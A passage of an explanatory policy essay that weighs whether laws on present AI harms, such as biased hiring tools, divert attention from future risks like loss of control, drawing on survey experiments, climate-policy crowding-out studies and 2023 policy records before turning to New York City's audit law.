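# Does regulating today's AI divert attention from future AI risks?

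## The claim, the opposing claim and what would test them

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) deal with two kinds of danger. Present harms are those that AI systems already cause, such as biased hiring decisions or sexual deepfakes (fake images of real people). Future risks are dangers that researchers expect from more capable systems, such as misuse that kills many people or the loss of human control over the systems. Many of the first AI laws dealt with present harms, and people who follow AI policy disagree about whether those laws help or hinder later work on future risks.

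The diversion claim holds that regulating present AI systems reduces the attention or effort given to future AI risks. The stepping-stone claim holds that rules for present systems make later rules for future risks easier to pass and enforce. Both are causal claims, though people on each side have mostly argued from analogy and plausibility. Both could be partly true, since a law might give inspectors training that proves useful later and still leave voters less worried than they should be.

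### An old split and a moving line

The split between concern about today's AI and concern about future AI is older than ChatGPT. Baum (2016) quoted Kate Crawford, then a principal researcher at Microsoft, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. She called superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". Over the next few years, researchers began to speak of a near-term camp, which worked on problems such as privacy and algorithmic bias, and a long-term camp, which worked on less certain prospects such as AI with broad superhuman abilities.

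Some researchers rejected the split between near- and long-term AI concerns early on. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, called it a mistake. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argued that "near" and "long" lie on a spectrum, and that capabilities should be considered separately from impacts. For example, a system that exists today may have its largest effects decades from now.

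The two camps still work separately. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) mapped co-authorship at twelve machine learning and language conferences from 2020 to 2025. They used the vocabulary of each author's papers to sort authors into safety (loss of control, deceptive systems), ethics (bias, accountability) and a mixed group, and found that 83.1% of co-author links joined people in the same category. Official assessments now divide the subject too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with contributions from over 100 experts, covers "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities and leaves fairness, privacy and human rights to other bodies.

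The line between present and future risks keeps moving as AI gains new capabilities. Finding flaws in software is a clear example. The 2024 edition of the same series, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)*, counted biased decisions and scams among the harms AI could already cause, and listed AI-enabled hacking among the risks that "could emerge". It found no substantial evidence yet that general-purpose AI could automate sophisticated cybersecurity tasks. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, later found that models complete apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024.

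In April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of high-severity flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, and another in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. Anthropic is describing its own product, but outsiders can check the flaws it describes in detail because maintainers have since patched them. By October 2026 Anthropic was offering advanced cyber capabilities with fewer blocks to security professionals who qualified.

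A law restricting models that find software flaws would have dealt with a future risk in 2024 and would deal largely with a present one now. The distinction between capabilities and impacts still matters, because the capability has arrived but the worst attacks it could support may not have. Sorting laws or bills into "present" and "future" therefore requires choosing the date at which they are sorted.

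### Three ways a rule could divert

People who make the diversion claim often run together three mechanisms, which can operate separately and call for different evidence.

Regulating today's AI could divert attention from future risks through false assurance, the belief that a danger is under control because a rule exists, when the rule does not control it. A legislature passes a law on some AI systems, and the public hears that AI is now regulated. People who don't know what the law covers conclude that somebody is watching over AI as a whole. They press less for further rules, and lawmakers who respond to public pressure don't address future risks. This would not happen if people never heard of the law, or if they heard of it and asked for more rules.

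This mechanism could apply to any AI law, not only to laws on present harms. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, warned of a "false sense of security" when he vetoed SB 1047, a bill about the most capable models. Advocates who work on present harms also use the argument. In *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argue that weak regulation can be as harmful as none because it legitimises what companies already do. Their example is facial recognition. Around 2019, as campaigners called for bans in policing and other sensitive areas, several technology companies switched from resisting regulation to claiming to support it. Washington state eventually passed a law, backed by Microsoft, that by their account provided for optional audits and consultation, when many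 advocates had wanted a ban on police use. Here a weak rule was passed instead of a strong one on the same harm, whereas the diversion claim requires a law on one danger to reassure people about a different danger.

Crowding out means that one issue or measure takes attention, money or support from another. The argument starts from a limited resource, such as legislative hours, newspaper space or the working time of a company's safety staff. A rule for present systems uses up some of that resource. The argument depends mostly on the assumption that this share would otherwise have gone to future risks, which is also the easiest part to doubt. A lawyer who documents the error rates of a hiring tool, for example, was probably never going to study loss of control. Crowding out is more plausible when a legislative committee has room for one AI bill in a session, or when a small team of testers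 must check the same model both for bias and for help with weapons.

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, an essay on how to treat unlikely disasters, the philosopher Price (2023) accepts that time and money are finite and that somebody has to choose. Price thinks this is a reason to work on both kinds of risk together, since separate specialists would duplicate effort. The legal scholars Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024), in *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, doubt that the two kinds of risk compete much for attention. In their view, the hard part is getting AI onto the policy agenda at all, and a political culture that recognises one AI risk will recognise others more readily. They offer no data, and their view is as much a guess as the opposite one. A weak law can also block a stronger one directly, whatever its effect on attention. Brennan and colleagues fear a federal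 law that requires some baseline disclosures and forbids the states to go further.

The remaining mechanism is that the law's own categories become hard to change. Legislators define "AI system", "developer" or "high risk" with current products in mind. Agencies then write guidance around those definitions, companies build compliance departments around them and courts interpret them. When a different sort of system arrives and fits the definitions badly, changing them means disrupting arrangements in which many people have a stake. The old definitions therefore stay, and the new danger either falls outside them or comes under duties designed for something else.

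The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank in Washington, has argued along these lines. AEI's *Regulating Complex and Uncertain AI Technologies* (2025) begins with attribute substitution, a bias described by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick in 2002, in which people who face a hard question answer an easier, related one without noticing. The article argues that regulators do the same when they treat a new technology as a version of an old one. Its modern precedent is broadband. European regulators applied access rules designed for telephone monopolies, and the article argues that companies invested less in rival networks as a result. It argues that policymakers are now applying risk management suited to older big-data tools to generative models, whose own developers cannot explain how they reach their outputs.

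Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) make a related argument in *The Stories We Govern By*. They compared the narratives of people who fear extinction from AI, people who want to accelerate AI and critical scholars who stress present harms, and concluded that each narrative narrows the policies that seem available. They credit the critical scholars with informing the EU AI Act. But they read one manifesto-style text for each group, so the study is better evidence about those texts than about how any law came to have its categories.

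### The man with the red flag

AEI's best-known illustration is Britain's Locomotives Act of 1865, which required a person carrying a red flag to walk at least sixty yards ahead of any self-propelled vehicle on the road and warn people with horses, so the vehicle could go no faster than the walker. Parliament repealed the law in 1896. Vermont passed a similar law in 1894 and repealed it two years later.

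AEI's *Can AI Regulation Really Make Us Safe(r)?* (2024) argues that the flag law gave false assurance, because the public had no need to learn how to behave around fast cars as long as a man with a flag gave warning. The 2025 article adds that the law took away the new machine's main benefit, speed, and guarded against the wrong danger, because legislators were thinking of runaway horses and an engine has no will of its own. When the rule ended, the article says, people did not get out of the way quickly enough and "many more people were harmed".

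The analogy captures something about how legislators treat familiar dangers, but it has several faults as an argument for the diversion claim. A vehicle moving at walking pace behind a man shouting warnings is less dangerous, so the public's confidence was largely justified while the flag rule was in force. By AEI's account, the trouble came with repeal, which makes the story a warning against dropping a protective rule suddenly. The worry about AI, by contrast, is that people will trust a rule that stays in force but does not control the danger.

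The 1865 law's categories covered the motor cars of the 1890s and slowed them down, whereas people who worry about future AI risks fear the opposite failure, that new systems will escape the old definitions. AEI gives no accident figures for the harm after repeal. A rise in deaths would be hard to interpret anyway, since more and faster cars would have produced one whatever pedestrians had learned.

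The most serious difference is in how people learn. Pedestrians could get used to cars through many separate accidents, each of which harmed only a few people. AEI recommends that we likewise resist the rush to regulate AI and learn from experience with it. That is sensible advice for chatbots that give wrong answers, but not for an engineered epidemic, because the first one could kill millions of people. As Price says, the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. AEI is arguing for less regulation, but someone who worries about future risks can accept the point about false assurance and still want more regulation of a different kind.

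### Rules as stepping stones

The simplest version of the stepping-stone claim is that regulating today's AI builds institutions that can also deal with future risks. A regulator that examines hiring software, for example, would already have engineers, powers to demand documents and some practice in reading them. Tokson and colleagues add that lawmakers can respond to a new threat more easily by amending an existing AI statute than by writing a new one. They also point to measures that address both present and future risks. Red teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a model to see how it fails, can reveal both toxic output and how much dangerous information the model contains. A government that screens models before release because of present harms also has a chance to catch a dangerous one.

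They also think fear of catastrophe can bring political momentum and money to AI regulation in general, and can win over people whom concerns about discrimination or privacy would not have persuaded. On this view, both kinds of risk strengthen the case for the same oversight.

The argument is strong for rules on models and much weaker for rules on uses. *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, the longer article by Arbel, Tokson and Lin on which the essay is based, argues for regulating AI as a technology, from research and development onwards, in addition to regulating particular uses. Such oversight plausibly helps with both current and future risks, because a bias test and a weapons test can start from the same access to the same model. But a law that makes employers audit their hiring software doesn't give anyone access to an advanced model before release.

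Path dependence is a second reason. *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* urges people with long-term concerns to take an interest in short-term policy, because today's research directions, policies and collaborations could significantly affect long-term outcomes. In a sentence that Price quotes, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh write that future decisions "might be heavily constrained by decisions made now". This is surely right, and it shows that early rules matter, but it doesn't favor either claim, because an early law can constrain later choices helpfully or harmfully depending on how well it is designed. The worry about fixed categories, for example, is itself a worry about path dependence.

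Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, go furthest in describing how the two camps could work together. They borrow a notion from constitutional law, the "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people settle on a policy without settling why it is right. Two conditions make one appropriate: the underlying disagreement looks intractable, and some shared practical problem is urgent. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is their precedent. For AI they suggest four areas where the camps could agree:

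- norms for publishing research that others might misuse
- limits on military AI
- protection of public debate from disinformation
- protection of citizens from opaque systems that steer what they see and think

On the last of these, one camp would be thinking of surveillance and commercial manipulation today, and the other of a future in which a single generation uses AI to lock in its values indefinitely. Both could support the same transparency rule. Stix and Maas also want such rules not to assume further advances in AI, and not to become obsolete when advances come. That would directly address the problem of fixed categories, if drafters can manage it.

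Their case for hurrying rests partly on history. Biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 set shared standards for work on recombinant DNA. American scientists who agreed on concrete goals and stayed in touch with Soviet colleagues helped prepare the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Nanotechnology researchers quarrelled in public in 2003 and, the two argue, missed a chance to engage politicians. AI experts who assume that one side can gain policymakers' attention only at the other's expense risk the same fate, because politicians may come to see them as rival interest groups. These examples bear on whether united experts have more influence than divided ones, but none shows a rule for a present harm becoming a rule for a future risk.

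Stix and Maas acknowledge weaknesses in their proposal. An agreement without shared reasons can break down when AI changes, and nobody will know in advance where. It can also cut short a discussion that would have led both sides to a better policy. And it may rest on phrases such as "responsible AI development", which give an appearance of agreement but commit no one to anything. In that last case, the method meant to build a stepping stone would produce something close to false assurance.

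### The same complaint in reverse

The better-known argument about distraction in AI policy is the opposite one, that talk of human extinction draws attention away from present harms. Crawford's remark was an early example. In 2023 *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", and Price's essay is a reply to it. Roytburg and Miller use the name "Distraction Argument" for the view that focusing on improbable catastrophes takes talent, funding and attention from harms that fall mostly on marginalised groups, and so delays justice for them.

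Evidence on that complaint does not settle the diversion claim. Suppose a survey experiment found that people shown headlines about AI doom stayed just as worried about bias. That would suggest that talk about future risks does not reduce concern about present harms. It would not show whether concern about catastrophe falls once a bias law passes, because a law creates legal definitions and can reassure people in a way that a frightening headline cannot. Present harms also have identifiable victims, lawyers who will represent them, and older statutes on discrimination and privacy. Future risks have fewer such supports, so the same loss of attention could do more damage to efforts to address them.

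### What a test would need

A test first needs some measure of the attention or effort devoted to future risks, such as bills, hearings, staff, spending, survey answers or research output. Roytburg and Miller measure research output. Of their 6,442 papers, 2,874 concern only safety, 2,959 only ethics and 609 both. The near-equal totals suggest that neither field has displaced the other, but they don't show whether either would have been larger if the other didn't exist. Papers are also a poor guide to what legislators do.

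The amount of work on future risks matters more than its share of the total. If a legislature went from 10 bills on present harms and 10 on future risks to 90 and 30 (invented numbers), the share of bills on future risks would halve even though their number tripled, so reporting only the share would be misleading.

The harder requirement is a comparison with what would have happened without the rule. Suppose a legislature takes up 10 bills on future risks in the year before it passes a law on hiring software and 15 in the year after. If a similar legislature without such a law went from 10 to 25 over the same period, the first took up 10 fewer bills than one might have expected, even though its total rose. A new model or a frightening incident can also raise interest in every kind of AI law at once. This can hide a diversion effect, or make an early law look like a stepping stone to a later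 one when both were responses to the news. More direct evidence for the stepping-stone claim would be a later law that, for example, amends the earlier one or gives new duties to the same office.

Any test of the diversion claim must also compare today's regulation with an alternative that could really have happened. A writer in Lawfare applied the same standard when defending SB 1047 and a New York law on advanced models against critics who preferred to wait for Congress. The writer argued that rejecting such laws makes sense only if a critic can describe a better one and has reason to think Congress will offer it. Similarly, if the alternative to a modest law on hiring software was no AI law at all, passing it did not displace legislation on future risks.

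Coverage gaps need to be checked separately from diverted attention. A law has a coverage gap when the kind of event lawmakers meant it to address falls outside its definitions. For example, some laws apply only to models trained with more than a set number of calculations, called a compute threshold. If a model below the threshold does the damage that worried the drafters, the law has a gap, even though the drafters may have thought about little besides future risks. The cause is a misplaced threshold rather than diverted attention. Conversely, a law with broad definitions can cover every relevant event and still persuade voters that they can stop worrying.

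Finding a gap takes only the text of the law and a good account of the event, but linking it to diversion is harder. The gap is evidence that the law's categories have hardened only if they then hinder a repair, for instance because companies defend the old definition or legislators believe they have already dealt with the matter. If the legislature amends the definition within a few months, the gap was an ordinary drafting error, and having a statute to amend may even have made the repair quicker.

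## Survey experiments on whether one worry displaces another

Survey experiments can provide a comparison that ordinary polls lack. Researchers randomly assign participants to groups, give each group something different to read, and then ask everyone the same questions. Because the assignment is random, a difference in answers that is too large to be chance must come from the reading. Researchers have used this method to test whether frightening news about future AI lowers concern about present harms, and whether a mild climate policy lowers support for a stronger one. Neither question is quite the same as whether regulating today's AI diverts attention from future risks, but the answers help show when it could.

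### Headlines about extinction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments to test whether talk of existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival, makes people care less about the harms AI already causes. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June, for a total of 10,800 participants, none of whom took part twice.

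One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, that presented AI as a catastrophic risk. A second group read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in topic but not in tone.

Participants then rated catastrophes, present harms and benefits. The first experiment asked how capable AI is of causing each. Hoes and Gilardi later decided that this question mixed up how probable an outcome is with how bad it would be, so they added separate questions about how likely each outcome is within ten years and what impact it would have if it happened.

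In the third experiment, participants thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophes and that present harms were more likely, but they rated the impact of the two about equally. This is odd because one of them threatens human survival, and it suggests that people don't use a ten-point scale to compare the sizes of disasters.

The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines, compared with reading nothing. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests some results will look significant by chance. The last column therefore gives P values adjusted for the number of tests. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as significant.

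| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause catastrophes | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
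| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. They did not make people think it was less capable of causing present harms, and in the first experiment they made people think it was more capable of causing those too.

One result suggests distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that narrowly missed significance after adjustment. The drop did not recur in the larger third experiment, so it was probably chance. However, the third experiment did not repeat the second exactly. Participants in the second, half of them British, each rated one statement of each kind, while those in the third were American and rated all the statements.

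A result of "no effect" also does not rule out a small effect. A rough calculation from the third experiment's coefficients and unadjusted P values suggests that none of the three ratings is likely to have fallen by more than about 0.2 points on its ten-point scale. If news about extinction distracts individual readers from present harms, it seems to do so only slightly. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concluded only that discussing long-term risks does not automatically reduce alertness to present problems.

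### From headlines to laws

The diversion claim is about the opposite effect, that focusing on present harms draws attention away from future risks. Participants already took present harms more seriously than catastrophes, and a competing concern may weaken a speculative worry even if it would not weaken a firmly held one.

The same data could answer part of this question, because the people who read about bias and misinformation also rated the catastrophes. The regression results in the article's text cover only the extinction headlines, but Hoes and Gilardi have made their data and code public, so anyone can run the other comparison.

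Even that comparison would cover only news of dangers, which can't reassure people as a law can. People who read about biased hiring software could plausibly become more worried about AI of every kind, but they might become less worried if they read that the legislature had banned it.

A law also lasts for years. It gives politicians an achievement to mention in speeches and companies a rule they can claim to follow. On the other hand, most voters will never read a statute, whereas participants in an experiment read what the researchers give them.

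People can also worry about a risk without demanding political action on it. Someone can remain very worried about engineered pandemics and still believe that the government is handling the risk adequately. The second experiment included questions about support for AI governance and policies, which come closer to what legislators respond to, but the published article focuses on ratings of capability, likelihood and impact.

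### The complaint in *Nature* and the record of 2023

The best-known complaint about talk of extinction is mostly about institutions, so experiments on individual readers can address only part of it. Nature's June 2023 editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, argued that the image of an all-powerful machine pushes nations to compete over AI, which brings technology companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. It also argued that this image lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. The editorial asked that the coming British summit on AI invite researchers who study AI's harms and people from the communities most at risk, a passage that Marginal Revolution's *Nature on AGI risk* (2023) quotes with apparent exasperation.

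*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks each objection into the causal steps it depends on. For the first objection to hold, talk of extinction must cause some of the extra hype and investment, and that investment must then distract people from present harms. Investment might have grown just as fast after ChatGPT without any warnings about extinction. The paper also notes, in favour of the stepping-stone claim, that regulation aimed at current harms may also reduce the chance of an existential catastrophe.

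Late in 2023, an AI governance analyst tried to check the complaint that concern about extinction risk draws attention away from AI's present harms. Interest in extinction risk had risen sharply that spring, after the release of GPT-4, an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and a one-sentence statement on extinction signed by leading researchers and executives. If the complaint was right, work on present harms should have suffered in the following months. The analyst looked at policy, internet searches, social media followers and grants, and also made a comparison with environmentalism.

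The policy record mostly contradicted the complaint. President Biden's executive order on AI, announced at the end of October, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Members of Congress introduced bills that year on deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference. The British summit in November was the main exception. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to extinction, and the fourth covered threats to democracy and rights. The analyst accepted this as some evidence of crowding out, though the organisers had said that other national and international processes were better suited to present harms.

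Google searches for "algorithmic bias" were 0.5 standard deviations higher after the spring than between ChatGPT's launch and the spring, and searches for "AI ethics" were 1.0 higher. Searches for lethal autonomous weapons fell by 0.5. Because interest in AI was rising generally, the analyst used a simple causal model to separate the effect of interest in extinction from the effect of interest in AI as a whole. Most of the estimated effects were indistinguishable from zero, but a rise of one standard deviation in interest in extinction went with a fall of 0.3 in searches for copyright and a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI.

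Prominent critics of AI's present harms also gained Twitter followers at least as quickly as before. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League a five-year grant of $570,000, and in August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three years. On 1 November ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on current harms.

The analyst concluded that these strands, each weak alone, gave some reason to think that attention to extinction had not so far taken attention or money away from present harms. The evidence covers only a few months, and foundations often take months to decide on a grant. The causal model also assumes that only general interest in AI drives both kinds of search, which the analyst admitted is false. The analyst disclosed being closer to the people who worry about extinction.

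The larger difficulty is that nobody can observe how 2023 would have gone without the warnings. GPT-4 made every question about AI more newsworthy, and present harms might have gained even more attention if the extinction statement had never appeared. Still, the two kinds of concern rose together. This fits the suggestion by Tokson, Arbel and Lin that the hard part is getting AI onto the agenda at all.

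Arvind Narayanan, a co-author of the sceptical newsletter *AI Snake Oil*, responded to Hoes and Gilardi's article by saying that he had been wrong about the distraction argument. He thought that neither individuals nor the coalitions that influence policy had been distracted. In his view, the safety and ethics coalitions had often benefited from each other since the executive order, even though they were generally unwilling to work together.

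Others still think the question is open or the complaint is justified. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the experiments as evidence against a simple effect on individuals, but leaves open the effects on institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) takes long-term risks seriously but objects that superintelligence receives disproportionate attention while existing models already urgently need governance.

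### Worry and attention during the pandemic

Psychologists use the term "finite pool of worry" for the hypothesis that people can only worry so much, so concern about the environment falls when another threat becomes prominent. Research on the 2008 recession found that economic trouble displaced concern about climate change. The COVID-19 pandemic was a much harsher test because it gave unusually many people something new to worry about at the same time.

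Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. They used four measures of how serious people thought climate change was. Three did not change significantly, and the fourth, its seriousness for "you and your family", fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Belief that climate change is real and caused by humans rose very slightly. Three months into lockdown, 55% of the sample called climate change the bigger threat to the world's future, while 33% chose COVID-19.

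People did talk about climate change less, though they still considered it serious. The same team examined almost 124 million tweets from the United Kingdom and found that the share containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% in its first six months.

This was not an experiment, and it had no comparison group of Britons who hadn't lived through the pandemic. School strikes and Australian wildfires in the same period could also have raised concern about the climate while the pandemic lowered it. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people, calls the evidence for the hypothesis mixed and cites other work in which worry about the climate did fall during the pandemic or armed conflicts. Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change may have become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry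 over the previous decade. People have had much less time to develop a lasting worry about AI catastrophe.

For the diversion claim, the difference between what people worry about and what they discuss matters more than whether they have a finite pool of worry. One issue can crowd out another in a legislature or newsroom without anyone becoming less worried. For example, a committee chair who still fears engineered pandemics can spend the whole session on hiring software. Even a well-designed survey of worry would not detect this.

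### Which worries make people want rules

Campaigners also study these reactions, to find out which messages will make people demand regulation. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people. Risks to jobs and to children had the most potential to mobilise people, while existential risk did worst in every demographic group. They argue that this is because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives.

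They also draw on June 2025 surveys of about 2,000 people in each of five countries. Respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. Yet in polls they cite, around 60% of people are concerned about losing control of AI, so many people have this worry without giving it much priority. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the extinction statement and the British summit, and rose only in late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to AI chatbots.

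Trippenbach and colleagues fear catastrophic risks, but they propose campaigning on everyday harms because this could create public demand for measures that reduce AI's risks more broadly. This is a version of the stepping-stone claim, in which public anger about present harms creates the political pressure that future risks can't.

Their test covers only the first half of the plan. It suggests that messages about children mobilise people better than messages about extinction, but not that the people mobilised will go on to support rules against catastrophic misuse. If a legislature responded to the anger by passing a law on chatbots for minors, the campaign might have an organised public ready to ask for more, or its supporters might feel that they had won and stop campaigning. Judging which is more likely requires evidence about how people respond to new regulation, rather than to messages.

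### When a mild policy lowers support for a strong one

The closest evidence comes from climate policy. In 2019 three behavioural scientists published six experiments on a tax of $40 per ton of carbon and a "nudge", a policy that steers people's choices without forbidding or taxing anything. Their nudge enrolled households in a renewable energy plan by default and let them opt out. Economists generally expect such a tax to cut emissions much more than the nudge, but people notice what the tax costs them.

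In the first three comparisons below, participants imagined they were policymakers. Half could adopt the tax or do nothing. The other half could adopt the tax, the nudge, both or neither, so they could have the nudge without giving up the tax. The next two used the same choice but varied the subject of the nudge. In the last three, everyone decided on both policies, but some considered the tax first and others the nudge first.

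| Comparison | Support for the tax without the nudge, or before it | Support for the tax with the nudge, or after it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First experiment, 201 people | 70% | 55% |
| Repeat with new participants | 72% | 63% |
| Same, with the tax's costs stressed | 46% | 38% |
| Green energy nudge, costs stressed | 45% | 26% |
| Retirement savings nudge, costs stressed | 44% | 44% |
| Order varied, general public | 61% | 43% |
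| Order varied, graduates of a public policy school | 76% | 59% |
| Order varied, final experiment | 70% | 60% |

Three of these drops (72 to 63, 46 to 38 and 70 to 60) are not statistically significant on their own, though at least one comes close. Pooling the environmental experiments shows a clear effect of about 0.3 standard deviations. The effect also appeared among the policy graduates, over half of whom said they held or had held a job that influenced public policy. The pattern also held outside climate policy, where first considering a nudge towards private retirement saving reduced the general public's support for expanding Social Security from 59% to 41%.

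Considering the tax first, by contrast, did not lower support for the nudge, which stayed around 86% among the general public. So people were not just tiring of the subject or refusing to adopt two policies at once. The researchers think that a cheap policy gives people false hope of solving the problem without paying for it. Participants generally rated the nudge as at least as effective as the tax.

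The final experiment tested two ways of removing the effect. Some participants read, before deciding, that the nudge would do little because most emissions come from other sources. Of these, 72% supported the carbon tax, slightly more than when the tax came first. Others read that the government could use the revenue to lower other taxes, and 73% of them supported the carbon tax. Neither piece of information significantly changed support for the nudge.

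Private action can have a similar effect. Seth Werfel surveyed about 12,000 people in Japan after the Fukushima disaster, when the government was urging everyone to save electricity. According to Stanford University's news report on the study (2017), half of them filled in a checklist of the energy-saving actions they took at home, and these people were about 13% less likely than the others to support a higher carbon tax. When Werfel then sent the checklist to some 200 people who hadn't received it the first time, those who ticked the most boxes turned against government action the most.

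A checklist with only one very easy action had no effect, which suggests that a measure must look substantial before it reassures anyone. In *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy when sufficient progress is perceived* (2017), Werfel attributes the fall in support to a perception that sufficient progress has been made. But the threshold can't be very high, because people who ticked a box saying that recycling is important were 15% less likely to support the tax. The drop was largest among those who said they cared most about the environment. Werfel told Scientific American that appeals to save energy at home "can actually deplete our political will".

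*Priming for individual energy efficiency action crowds out support for national climate change policy* (2022) reports a similar effect in agriculture, after researchers asked people to think about low-cost ways of cutting emissions. But Gao (2019) found that adopting low-carbon technology improved people's attitudes towards climate change, which looks more like a stepping stone than displacement. Raimi's review, *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support for climate policies* (2021), recommends presenting a small action as a step towards the larger goal.

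### What the climate results imply for AI laws

The comparison with retirement saving matters most here because it showed that a nudge reduced support for the carbon tax only when both addressed the same problem. A law against biased hiring software and a rule against AI-assisted bioweapons address different problems, much as pensions and carbon emissions do, so on that reading the first should not reduce support for the second. Hoes and Gilardi's data fit this reading. They include a factor analysis, which checks which answers tend to go together, and participants' ratings of existential risks and present harms formed two separate groups.

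Yet pensions and emissions don't share a name. If newspapers call the hiring law "the state's AI law", readers who know nothing else about it may think both measures address one problem called AI. Whether a law on present harms falsely reassures people about future risks would then depend on how the law is described to them.

The climate results better fit a different danger, that a weak law about future risks will displace a strong one. A statute under which developers need only publish their safety plans is roughly like the nudge, with binding limits in the place of the carbon tax. As the AI Now Institute describes it, Washington state's facial recognition law followed the same pattern for a present harm.

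The effect should also be smaller for AI because the public has less motive to believe that a weak rule is enough. Believing in the nudge excused people from paying a tax on heating and petrol, whereas rules on AI developers mostly cost the developers money, at least visibly. Company executives and politicians who want an excuse to do less are more like the taxpayers.

All of these climate experiments also measured opinions about policies that were hypothetical or not yet adopted, so they could not show whether a ten-point fall in support would have stopped a tax from passing.

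### An experiment on AI laws

None of the experiments above tested whether telling participants that an AI law exists changes how worried they are about future risks or how much further regulation they want. Such an experiment would be simple to run, and researchers could design it to avoid the faults of the existing ones.

It would need at least five groups, each of which reads one short news item of similar length and tone:

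- a report on biased hiring software, with no mention of any law
- the same report, followed by the news that the legislature has passed "an AI law"
- the same again, with a sentence explaining that the law covers only hiring and does nothing about weapons or loss of control
- the report followed by news of a law on the most capable models
- a report on something unrelated to AI

The most important comparison is between the second group and the first. Comparing the second group with readers of the unrelated report would mix two effects, because any story about a new AI law also reminds readers that AI causes harm, and that reminder may raise their worry while the law lowers it. The third group's version repeats the step that removed the effect in the climate experiments. If support for further rules fell in the second group but not in the third, the problem would be misunderstanding, and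 a clearer description of the law could solve it. If support rose in the second group, that would be evidence for the stepping-stone claim.

Surveys should ask participants separately how worried they are about a catastrophe, whether they think existing law already controls it, and whether they would support a specific further rule, such as mandatory testing before release. Earlier studies did not distinguish these questions. If regulation creates false assurance, participants would become more likely to think existing law controls the risk, and then less likely to support a further rule, even if they stayed just as worried. Some questions should also make participants choose between issues, such as by dividing a fixed number of hours of legislative time among them, because people can easily support everything when they don't have to give anything up.

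The experiment would need about 1,500 people per group, or roughly 7,500 in all, to detect a fall from 60% to 55% in support for a further rule, by the usual standards of statistical power. Hoes and Gilardi recruited more people than that. The researchers should also question the same people again some weeks later, since an effect that fades within days would hardly matter in politics.

A study outside the laboratory would be harder but more realistic. Researchers could survey residents of a state before and after a widely reported AI law takes effect, and do the same in a similar state without one. They could also ask people in both states whether they had heard of any AI law, because a law can reassure only people who know about it.

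## Laws on automated decisions in New York City and Colorado

New York City and Colorado were among the first American governments to regulate software that helps decide who gets a job. Both laws deal only with present harms, so if such laws divert attention from future risks, there might be signs of it in these two cases. New York's law has been in force since July 2023, long enough for outsiders to study what employers and inspectors do. Colorado's 2024 law never took effect, but the state's politicians spent two years arguing over it.

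### How New York's audits work

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers "automated employment decision tools", meaning software that scores, ranks or classifies job applicants or employees seeking promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

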